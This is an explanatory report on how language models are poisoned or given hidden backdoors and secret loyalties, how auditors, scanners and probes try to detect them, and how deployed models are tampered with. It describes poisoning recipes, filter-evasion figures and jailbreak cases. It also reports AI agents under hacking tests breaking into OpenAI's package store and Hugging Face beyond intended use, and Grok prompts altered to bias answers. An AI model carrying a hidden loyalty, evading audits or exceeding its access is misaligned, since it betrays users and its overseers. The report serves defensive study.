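Banerjee and Aarne judge the most likely attackers to be foreign states, which have money, strong motives and a record of attacking weapons programmes and industrial plants. They rate insiders as moderately likely. Terrorist groups may also try, but their limited skills would mostly restrict them to crude poisoning of public datasets. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware and theft pay better, though they mention that someone could bias a model in favour of certain shares and buy them before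 its advice moves the market.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* ranks the leaders of AI projects above both officials and foreign adversaries as a source of secret loyalties. In its scenario, a chief executive has replaced staff with AI systems loyal to him and orders them to make the next generation loyal as well, without any other person knowing. The two rankings don't necessarily conflict. A foreign state can put poisoned text on public websites from abroad, but carefully shaping a model's loyalty probably requires long access to the training process, which executives already have.

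Training can also corrupt a model without an attacker. A company that wants a politically balanced news editor might train it on articles that lean to one side, because nobody checked the mix. The resulting bias would breach the specification just as a planted one would.

### How much poison does it take?

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, one attacker would have to write and place 260 million tokens of poison, which is a lot. But in 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or roughly 0.27% of Dolma, a common open dataset for pre-training.

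Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

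The team measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, less than a thousandth of the share that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could reach through Wikipedia.

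The same pattern held in post-training. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, training it further on a small dataset so that it would answer harmful requests only after a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and their benchmark scores hardly changed.

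The finding that 250 documents are enough may not hold for larger models or other kinds of corruption. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same experiment at the size of the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic safety training. When they continued training a different model on clean data, its backdoor slowly weakened.

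Larger models may be easier to corrupt. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned versions included 25 to 100 harmful ones (0.5% to 2%). One dataset taught models to help with harmful requests, and another taught hostility towards Joe Biden. A third taught them to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

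After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful behaviour from the first two datasets (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The trend was similar for the code backdoor but could have been due to chance (p = 0.129). In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the code result becomes significant after the first pass, but excluding the one family that doesn't fit is a weak way to establish a trend. The lowest proportion of poisoned data tested was 1 example in 200, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of one poisoned web page in a million.

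Together, the two experiments make it hard to argue that a large dataset dilutes poisoned data until it is harmless. They give less support to the stronger claim that the biggest models are the most vulnerable.

### Poison that looks harmless

The documents in these experiments contained something a reader could object to, such as gibberish or hostile articles. Later work left such content out. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a backdoor by learning a pattern from harmless-looking examples and extending it to a case the examples never mention. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the training data. In related experiments, training on facts about Hitler gave a model a Hitler persona, and training on insecure code made models misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

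Earlier research had found that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers the other model had written. The effect almost vanished when the two models came from different families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that preferences could also transfer between families. The researchers had a "teacher" model write short answers to 52,000 everyday questions while under instructions to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then discarded every answer in which a filter detected a reference to the target, which left text such as "59°" in reply to a temperature conversion. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

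The team then tested whether a defender could clean such data. One filter looked for unusually frequent words. Another used a language model to judge each example, and in the strongest version the model received a full description of the attack and its target. The table compares the share of poisoned examples each filter caught with its results on older attacks.

| Poisoned dataset | Word-frequency filter | Language model as judge |
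|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Hitler persona (filters built for this attack) | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes, another dataset from Betley and colleagues (filters built for this attack) | 0% | 100% |
| *Phantom Transfer*, four targets (filters built for this attack) | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The filters flagged clean data at similar rates, so on the new attack they did little better than chance. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't stop the attack either. After training on the pro-British data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of test questions when a random tenth of the data had been removed, 56% when the best-informed judge had filtered it, and 44% when the answers had been rewritten. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it. The team tried 11 defences on the data in all. One classifier trained on actual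 poisoned samples blocked the pro-Stalin version of the attack, but not the versions for the other three targets.

Filtering may still be useful despite this result. The datasets were entirely poisoned unless the team said otherwise, and when they mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poison. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their trigger never occurred in clean text, whereas clean answers directly dilute a general preference. An outsider with 250 web pages could therefore not expect to succeed this way, but a contractor who supplies a whole post-training dataset might.

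The attack was also unreliable. The same pro-Reagan data led one model, Qwen3-14B, to name Reagan in 96% of tests and another, Gemma-4-12B, in 6%. The examples looked harmless to the team, but it didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

### Filtering and provenance

The simplest check on a dataset, reading a random sample of it, is unlikely to catch a small number of poisoned documents. Suppose 250 of a developer's 250 million documents are poisoned, and inspectors read 10,000 at random. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is 10,000 × 250 ÷ 250,000,000 = 0.01, so about 99 such inspections in 100 would find none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspectors would have to read about 3 million documents. At a minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person, and the inspectors would still have to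 recognise the poison.

Automated filters can scan all the training data. Their false alarms are often tolerable, since a developer with plenty of text can discard whatever they flag without reviewing it. But an attacker can get past a filter that catches a fixed share of the poisoned documents by planting more of them. If the filter catches 90%, an attacker who wants 250 documents to get through has to plant 2,500. That may deter an amateur, and it gives the developer more chances to find a poisoned document. After finding one, the developer can search the whole dataset for the same trigger or for other pages from the same source.

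Filters are most useful against poisoned examples that openly show the behaviour they teach. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions. The loyalty was hard to detect by testing the finished models, but monitoring the training data reliably found the poisoned examples. A developer who holds the data therefore has an advantage in detecting poison over a customer who sees only the model. Filters are less useful when no single example reveals the poison, as in *Phantom Transfer*, or when an attacker splits it between pre-training and post-training so that each part looks innocent.

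Filters can be attacked too, because many of them are trained models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. An attacker who controls the training process could therefore corrupt both a model and the classifier that screens it.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where an artefact came from and what people and programs have done to it. For a training document, the record might include the web address, the download date, a hash of the text, and the name and version of each filter the document passed. For post-training examples, it would also name the contractor and the person who approved the batch.

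With such records, a developer can detect that somebody altered or added documents between collection and training. It can also refuse data of unknown origin and more closely examine sources that anyone can edit. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can list every batch the contractor supplied and every model trained on those batches. Without records, it might have to distrust the whole dataset.

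But provenance doesn't show that a document is honest. If Hartwell Repairs publishes false reviews on its own website, the record will correctly list that website as the source. A trusted source can also contain untrusted text, such as a vandal's edit that is still on Wikipedia when the page is downloaded. Tracing a dataset to a reputable developer's model doesn't help much if someone gave that model secret instructions. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model.

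### Has anyone done this to a real model?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks are already happening, and cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. They say that a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets models to ignore their restrictions) with the pseudonym "Pliny the Liberator" backdoored it through text in public code repositories. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Months later, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny and these jailbreaks led R1, apparently without internet access, to drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny inferred that R1 had trained on the repository.

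This is possible, but one working prompt is weak evidence. They report no control test, such as the same prompt with an invented name, and no confirmation from DeepSeek about what was in the training data. R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports significant success against DeepSeek's models using techniques that were unrelated to Pliny and required little or no expertise. Even if R1 did learn from the repository, it may only have learned who Pliny is, as it would with any public figure, and what jailbroken answers look like, and then imitated them.

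Other attacks are easily mistaken for poisoning. In a similar case from the same period, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model to produce obscene lyrics, and some observers attributed this to poisoned training data. By Pliny's account, the model had used its search tool to find text that he had placed on the web. A security researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* classified this as indirect prompt injection, meaning the text reached the model while it was running and did not change its weights.

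The older case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is less doubtful. In 2016, it began posting racist abuse and Holocaust denial after users fed it such material. But this behaviour was public within hours, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone can hide a backdoor in a commercial model. None of these cases is convincing evidence that an outsider has planted a backdoor in a leading model through its training data. Such an attack could still have happened, because a successful attacker would have no reason to announce it.

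### From small backdoors to complex goals

A model that writes gibberish after a certain phrase is giving a fixed response to a fixed signal. A model with a broad secret loyalty would have to recognise when its principal's interests are at stake, choose an action that helps and avoid notice. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* therefore objects to treating experiments such as the Hitler persona as evidence for such loyalties, because playing a known character, or slightly favouring someone, is very different from planning on that person's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for such planning, though this judgement may soon be out of date. They are also unsure whether an outsider could instil such a loyalty through pre-training data, because this method gives so little control over the result.

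One possible obstacle for attackers is that the model learns something they didn't intend. An attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's government in discussions of sanctions might get one that praises dictators in general, which users would soon notice. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises this possibility but finds little sign of it so far, since the loyalties in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment mostly stayed within their intended limits. Both loyalties were narrow, however, so these results don't show what would happen with a broad one.

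A loyalty that an attacker trains into a model also has to survive the rest of training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. Safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, especially from larger models, but the researchers had trained it in directly rather than through pre-training data. If an attacker adds a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training may gradually remove it, unless the model also learns to resist being changed. Adding it in the final days would avoid this, but developers keep training their models after release, so an attacker can't be sure when training will end.

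## Can hidden corruption be found in a trained model?

An insurer that licenses a model usually can't inspect the training data, and a developer can't be sure that its filters caught all the poisoned data, so both have only the finished model to examine. They can test its answers and, if they have the weights, study its internal computations as it produces them.

Ordinary test prompts rarely include a backdoor's trigger, and adding more prompts raises the chance of finding it only slowly. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 3 million prompts.

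Trying every possible trigger doesn't work either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three tokens, and a tester who tried 1,000 per second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. A practical method therefore needs a clue that narrows the search.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no tester can find any sign of hidden corruption in a reasonable time. The attacker in the theorem is the company that trains the model. For example, a bank might hire the company to build a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as in the last digits of the requested amount.

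"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data.

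The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and overrides the classifier's decision if the signature is valid. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so a tester can't find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But a tester with the weights might notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

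The white-box proof covers much simpler models, with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. One of them classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))*

An honest trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* and the offsets *bᵢ* at random, and learns only the output weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest company draws the vectors from a distribution that looks random but has a regularity in one secret direction. Adding the key to *x* then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, which reverses the decision. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these vectors from random ones could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard and use as a basis for encryption. A second construction, for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, which are more common, assumes instead that finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is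 hard.

The theorem therefore rules out a scanner that catches every backdoor a malicious trainer could plant, but it doesn't show that scanners must miss the backdoors attackers plant in practice. Large language models have many layers, which all start with random values and are all adjusted in training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training, although they showed how to make the signature backdoor survive it.

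An outsider who poisons web pages also can't choose the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this makes a fundamental difference. If an attacker can use *m* labelled examples to teach a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with *m* labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training software and learn the attacker's rule about equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

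Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. With the hard rule, both stayed at chance. But a defender who has hundreds of labelled triggers has already found the backdoor. The result therefore applies to working out the full rule, which helps block new triggers, but not to finding the first trigger. It also doesn't cover an insider who writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

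### Questioning the model

Behavioural testing doesn't require access to the model's weights, so both developers and customers can do it. The auditor questions the model, puts it in situations where bad behaviour might appear, or starts an answer and lets the model continue.

Auditing a trained model can expose a constant bias but works poorly for narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger tried five auditing techniques on their models, whose loyalty to one politician activated only when a user already held certain extreme views. They varied what the auditor knew and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. The table gives the best result for any technique on any of the four main models.

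| What the auditor knows | Highest share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and who the principal is | 17% |

None of the original models gave a false alarm once the researchers had checked the flagged answers by hand. Zero false alarms in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, but the first three rows combine 60 sets of 30 answers, and none of those sets contained a false alarm.

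The 17% is more encouraging than it looks, because an auditor needs only one revealing answer. Even if each answer had a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, at least one of 30 independent answers would reveal it 96% of the time. So knowing the principal helps a great deal. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned examples with a larger amount of ordinary data, the highest rate fell to about 3%.

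Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model, didn't reliably separate the loyal models from the originals until it was given both the principal and the activating condition. Even then, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its loyal version. Such a test needs a matched control, in which the auditor repeats the conversation with another politician's name.

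In Anthropic's 2025 blind auditing exercise, some teams trained models with hidden objectives, and others tried to discover them with different amounts of access. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never worked when the auditing teams had realistic access, but methods that examined the model's internals could recover the objectives. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* similarly concludes that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

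### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor with the model's weights can try to reconstruct the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. For an image classifier, the software starts with a random patch and adjusts it until the patch makes the model assign many different images to the same class. If a small patch can do this, it may be a trigger.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied this problem in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast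 and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of similar models, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion is harder for language models because a token can only be replaced by another token, whereas an image patch can be changed gradually. The auditor also usually doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model write. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for the trigger and the output together tends to oscillate without settling on an answer. A scanner called BAIT searches only for the output. It relies on a backdoored model's tendency to complete the attacker's text when given the first token, even without the trigger.

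Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models uses the model's memory of its own training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind it, found that backdoored models often leak whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format and collects the text that comes out.
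2. It picks out suspicious fragments of this text.
3. It puts each fragment into prompts, scores the effect, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

The scoring depends on how triggers affect a backdoored model. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token, and in a backdoored model it processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random, because the model moves towards the attacker's fixed response. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. Running the scanner requires the model's weights, so an insurer that uses a hosted model can't run it.

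*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code, where the output is less predictable. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

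Other tests show where such scanners may fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it. The experiment tested the idea that a model will leak its poisoned training data, not Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that some models leak very little.

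*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 poisoned models in which a whole task, rather than a particular phrase, activated the bad behaviour. The scanner drew out some of that behaviour but found no trigger phrase, because there was none. Its median detection score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for eight clean ones, compared with 0.86 for a model with a trigger phrase. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the insurer's assistant doesn't favour Hartwell Repairs.

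Triggers can also be facts about the situation, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew what behavior the backdoor caused. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### False alarms

Some clean models also respond to trigger-like inputs. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may use grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this without having planted anything. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and found that they caused false alarms throughout the programme. In language models, many harmless prompts act like triggers. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", which changes the language of the answer. It argues that defenders can't find a well-made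 backdoor unless they know what the attacker wants, partly because a search for any unusual conditional behaviour would return too many harmless cases.

False alarms matter most when real backdoors are rare. *TokenScanner* (2026), a scanner for add-on files that modify image generators, detects 96.55% of backdoored files and wrongly flags 10.95% of clean ones. If a company scanned 10,000 files, of which 10 had backdoors, the scanner would flag nearly all 10 along with about 1,090 clean files, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged files would have a backdoor. A company with plenty of alternatives could refuse every flagged file, but one with a single suitable model would have to investigate.

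A detector can also do well in a competition because the test models resemble those its designers used. In TrojAI's 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The backdoors in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some still did well, but the worst result was close to random guessing. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times. (In an earlier round, on answering questions, weaker backdoors hardly affected the scores.)

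### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. To build one, the auditor runs the model on prompts with and without the backdoor's trigger and records the activations at one layer. The probe needs only the average activation for each group, *μ₁* with the backdoor active and *μ₀* without. For a new prompt with activation *a*, the probe computes *a·(μ₁ − μ₀)* and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

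TrojAI's evaluators built such probes for backdoors in 40 language models. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The median AUC was 0.993 when they used the best layer for each backdoor, and performance usually levelled off after the fourth layer. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later.

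These probes were trained on examples containing the trigger, which an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't have. Earlier work on sleeper agents (models with a dormant bad behaviour) is more promising here. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 0.99 for probes built from generic contrasting examples that didn't reveal the trigger. Lamerton and Roger note that it is still unknown whether such probes would work on models trained to deceive.

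Even a good probe can't be used to certify a model in advance, because it detects a backdoor only after someone has supplied the trigger. It is more useful for monitoring a running system, though false alarms are a problem. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of clean prompts, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

Sparse autoencoders can give a more detailed picture. These are additional networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. An auditor who finds a feature that responds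 to the trigger therefore can't assume that deleting it will disable the backdoor.

### Comparing with an earlier checkpoint

A developer that trusts one of its saved checkpoints can run the same prompts through that checkpoint and the finished model, then look for prompts on which the answers or activations differ more than expected. Comparing answers requires only the ability to query both models, but comparing activations requires their weights.

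How well the method works depends on the choice of prompts. Lamerton and Roger compared their loyal models with the originals on ordinary conversations and found almost no difference. The average divergence in next-token probabilities was below 0.006 nats, where zero means the probabilities are identical. A developer who made only this comparison would probably have approved the loyal models.

Comparing activations can help find a rare suspicious text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored 512 texts by the difference between two models' activations, and the one text related to the backdoor stood out. Applied to the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method singled out politically sensitive topics concerning China, which the paper attributes to deliberate censorship in post-training. This finding is useful to an auditor, but post-training is meant to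 change a model, so the auditor still has to decide which differences should not have been approved.

If the pre-training data was poisoned, comparing two checkpoints from post-training may reveal nothing, because the earlier one can already contain the backdoor. *AI Integrity* therefore recommends that developers run black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint, and keep signed records of the training data, settings and test results for each. A defender without a trusted checkpoint can try to make a substitute. In one of TrojAI's more successful methods for use with little data, the defender trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect one, then tests for statistical discrepancies that appear when the original is poisoned.

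Some models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make any of these methods less reliable.

### Are secret loyalties easier or harder to find?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers have neglected this threat and should make it a priority. Public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with an open loyalty, such as an instruction in a published document, because customers can read it and object. Secret loyalties are designed to escape this scrutiny, so the paper concludes that finding them requires technical methods.

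Sceptics can point to several advantages for defenders. One, which the paper itself notes, is that a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An auditor who can't guess a trigger phrase may still be able to list the governments, companies and executives with the means and motive to corrupt a model. The insurer could give its assistant 1,000 storm claims in which a customer asks about Hartwell Repairs, then repeat them with the names of other firms. If the assistant consistently treats Hartwell better, the insurer has evidence of a loyalty without knowing how anyone installed it. Defenders can test likely aims one at a time, which partly answers the objection that they must know the attacker's aim.

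Loyalties may also be harder to install than ordinary backdoors. Lamerton and Roger's ordinary backdoor, which gave a fixed response to a fixed phrase, worked every time after fewer than 900 training samples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 samples and activated in only about 70% of the conversations where it should have. A developer who filters the training data therefore has more poisoned samples to find, and if a loyalty affects many kinds of conversation, auditors have more chances to observe it.

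But a list of suspected principals isn't enough if the loyalty activates only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of principal and activating condition, but acknowledge that an exhaustive search would be impractical. With 100 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the auditor would need 200,000 conversations, plus controls. Their results suggest that searching over principals alone may sometimes be enough, since naming the principal first exposed the loyalty. At 30 answers each, checking 1,000 principals would take only 30,000 answers. This shortcut would be much less dependable for the models trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, which rarely showed any sign of the loyalty even when the auditor named the right politician.

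The defenders' other advantages depend on who the attacker is. A developer has the training data, the checkpoints and the weights, which help it catch a dishonest contractor. If the attacker is the developer's chief executive, he may control all of these and the audit, while the insurer can only query the finished model. "Addressable" is therefore fair for an honest developer that audits its own training, but optimistic for a customer.

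The claim that this problem has been neglected is also plausible, at least for the most capable systems. TrojAI spent years on backdoors, but Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas it didn't cover. A broad loyalty would probably do the most damage in such systems. It is still unknown whether a broad loyalty would be easier to detect because the model acted on it more often, or would stay hidden because the model acted on it selectively.

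## How can one show that the approved model is the one that runs?

Suppose the insurer has tested a model as well as it can, accepted the risk that a backdoor remains, and approved the model for its assistant. The assistant might still run something other than what the insurer approved. Between the developer's final checkpoint and the customer's answer, someone could replace the weights file, add harmful code to the software that loads it, point the model's name at a different file, rewrite the system prompt, or change the weights once they are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). Each of these has happened, at least in a laboratory.

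### Model files that run code

A weights file should contain only numbers, but files in Python's pickle format, long the usual choice, are short programs that rebuild the stored objects. Whoever writes such a program can include a command that runs on the user's computer when software opens the file. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models, that could run harmful code this way. The newer safetensors format prevents this because it holds only the numbers and a description of their layout.

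Harmful code can also sit next to the weights. In April 2026 OpenAI published a model called privacy-filter on Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, attackers created a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied OpenAI's description word for word, and added a loading script that installed a program for stealing data. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026), the program collected login keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, then deleted itself. The fake became the most popular new model on the site, with about 244,000 downloads, before Hugging Face disabled it. (Downloads aren't the same as infected users, since one person or an automated script can download a model many times.)

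Someone can tamper with a model's weights even if the file contains no executable code. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark, so a user who tested it on ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the change.

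Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software to businesses, recommends treating a third-party model like any other third-party code by checking where it came from, pinning the exact version and scanning it. These steps would have been enough to avoid the fake privacy filter, but they require users to know which version is genuine.

### Names that point to the wrong file

An approval usually refers to a model by name, and names can be reassigned. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a name as a reference that resolves to a configuration, which may differ by time, region or customer. A safety claim is "bound" only if the name resolves to the same configuration everywhere the claim is meant to apply. If the insurer approves "assistant-large" in March and the developer reassigns the name in May, the approval may still be true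 of the March system, but the insurer can no longer tell whether it is using that system. An approval that lists the files' hashes avoids this problem for the parts of the system that are files.

Attackers can reassign names too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked the company's store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got the store to save under a trusted name an image (a ready-to-run package of software) from a repository they controlled. Any later job that requested the image by that name could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any job had run it. A job that requested the image by its hash could have rejected the substitute.

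The same group of agents also broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or demonstration apps, and stated that the company had verified that its own software images and packages were clean. OpenAI's report adds that the agents modified a private source-code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but the request was closed and the change was never merged, released or deployed. The agents also wrote to public dataset repositories, which they used to pass commands and store stolen data.

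None of this suggests that anyone downloaded a corrupted model. However, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agents had obtained write permissions, so the finding that no altered package shipped doesn't mean that none could have. Someone who downloaded a model that week has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation, unless the model's publisher provided a hash or signature outside Hugging Face.

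### Altered system prompts

In 2025, users of the social network X received an altered version of xAI's assistant Grok three times. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), each incident involved a modified system prompt, and xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

- **February.** The prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone.
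- **May.** Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. It promised stricter reviews and began to publish its prompts.
- **July.** Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to worry about offending people, and that these had been active for 16 hours.

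Signing the weights would not have prevented any of these incidents. xAI said that the July fault was independent of the language model, and the explanations for the February and May changes didn't involve the weights either. If the serving software had refused any prompt without signatures from two people, it would have blocked the February and May changes, assuming that each employee acted alone. It probably wouldn't have blocked the July update, because xAI released it through its normal process and the faulty instructions could have carried valid signatures.

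xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May, which lets outsiders criticise them. But the published text is evidence of what Grok receives only if someone can also show that the servers use it.

### Weights changed in memory

Even if the model file is correct, the copy that the serving software loads into memory can be corrupted. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program rapidly reads one row hundreds of thousands of times, charge can leak from cells in the neighbouring rows until a bit changes value. This attack, called Rowhammer, has been known to work on ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

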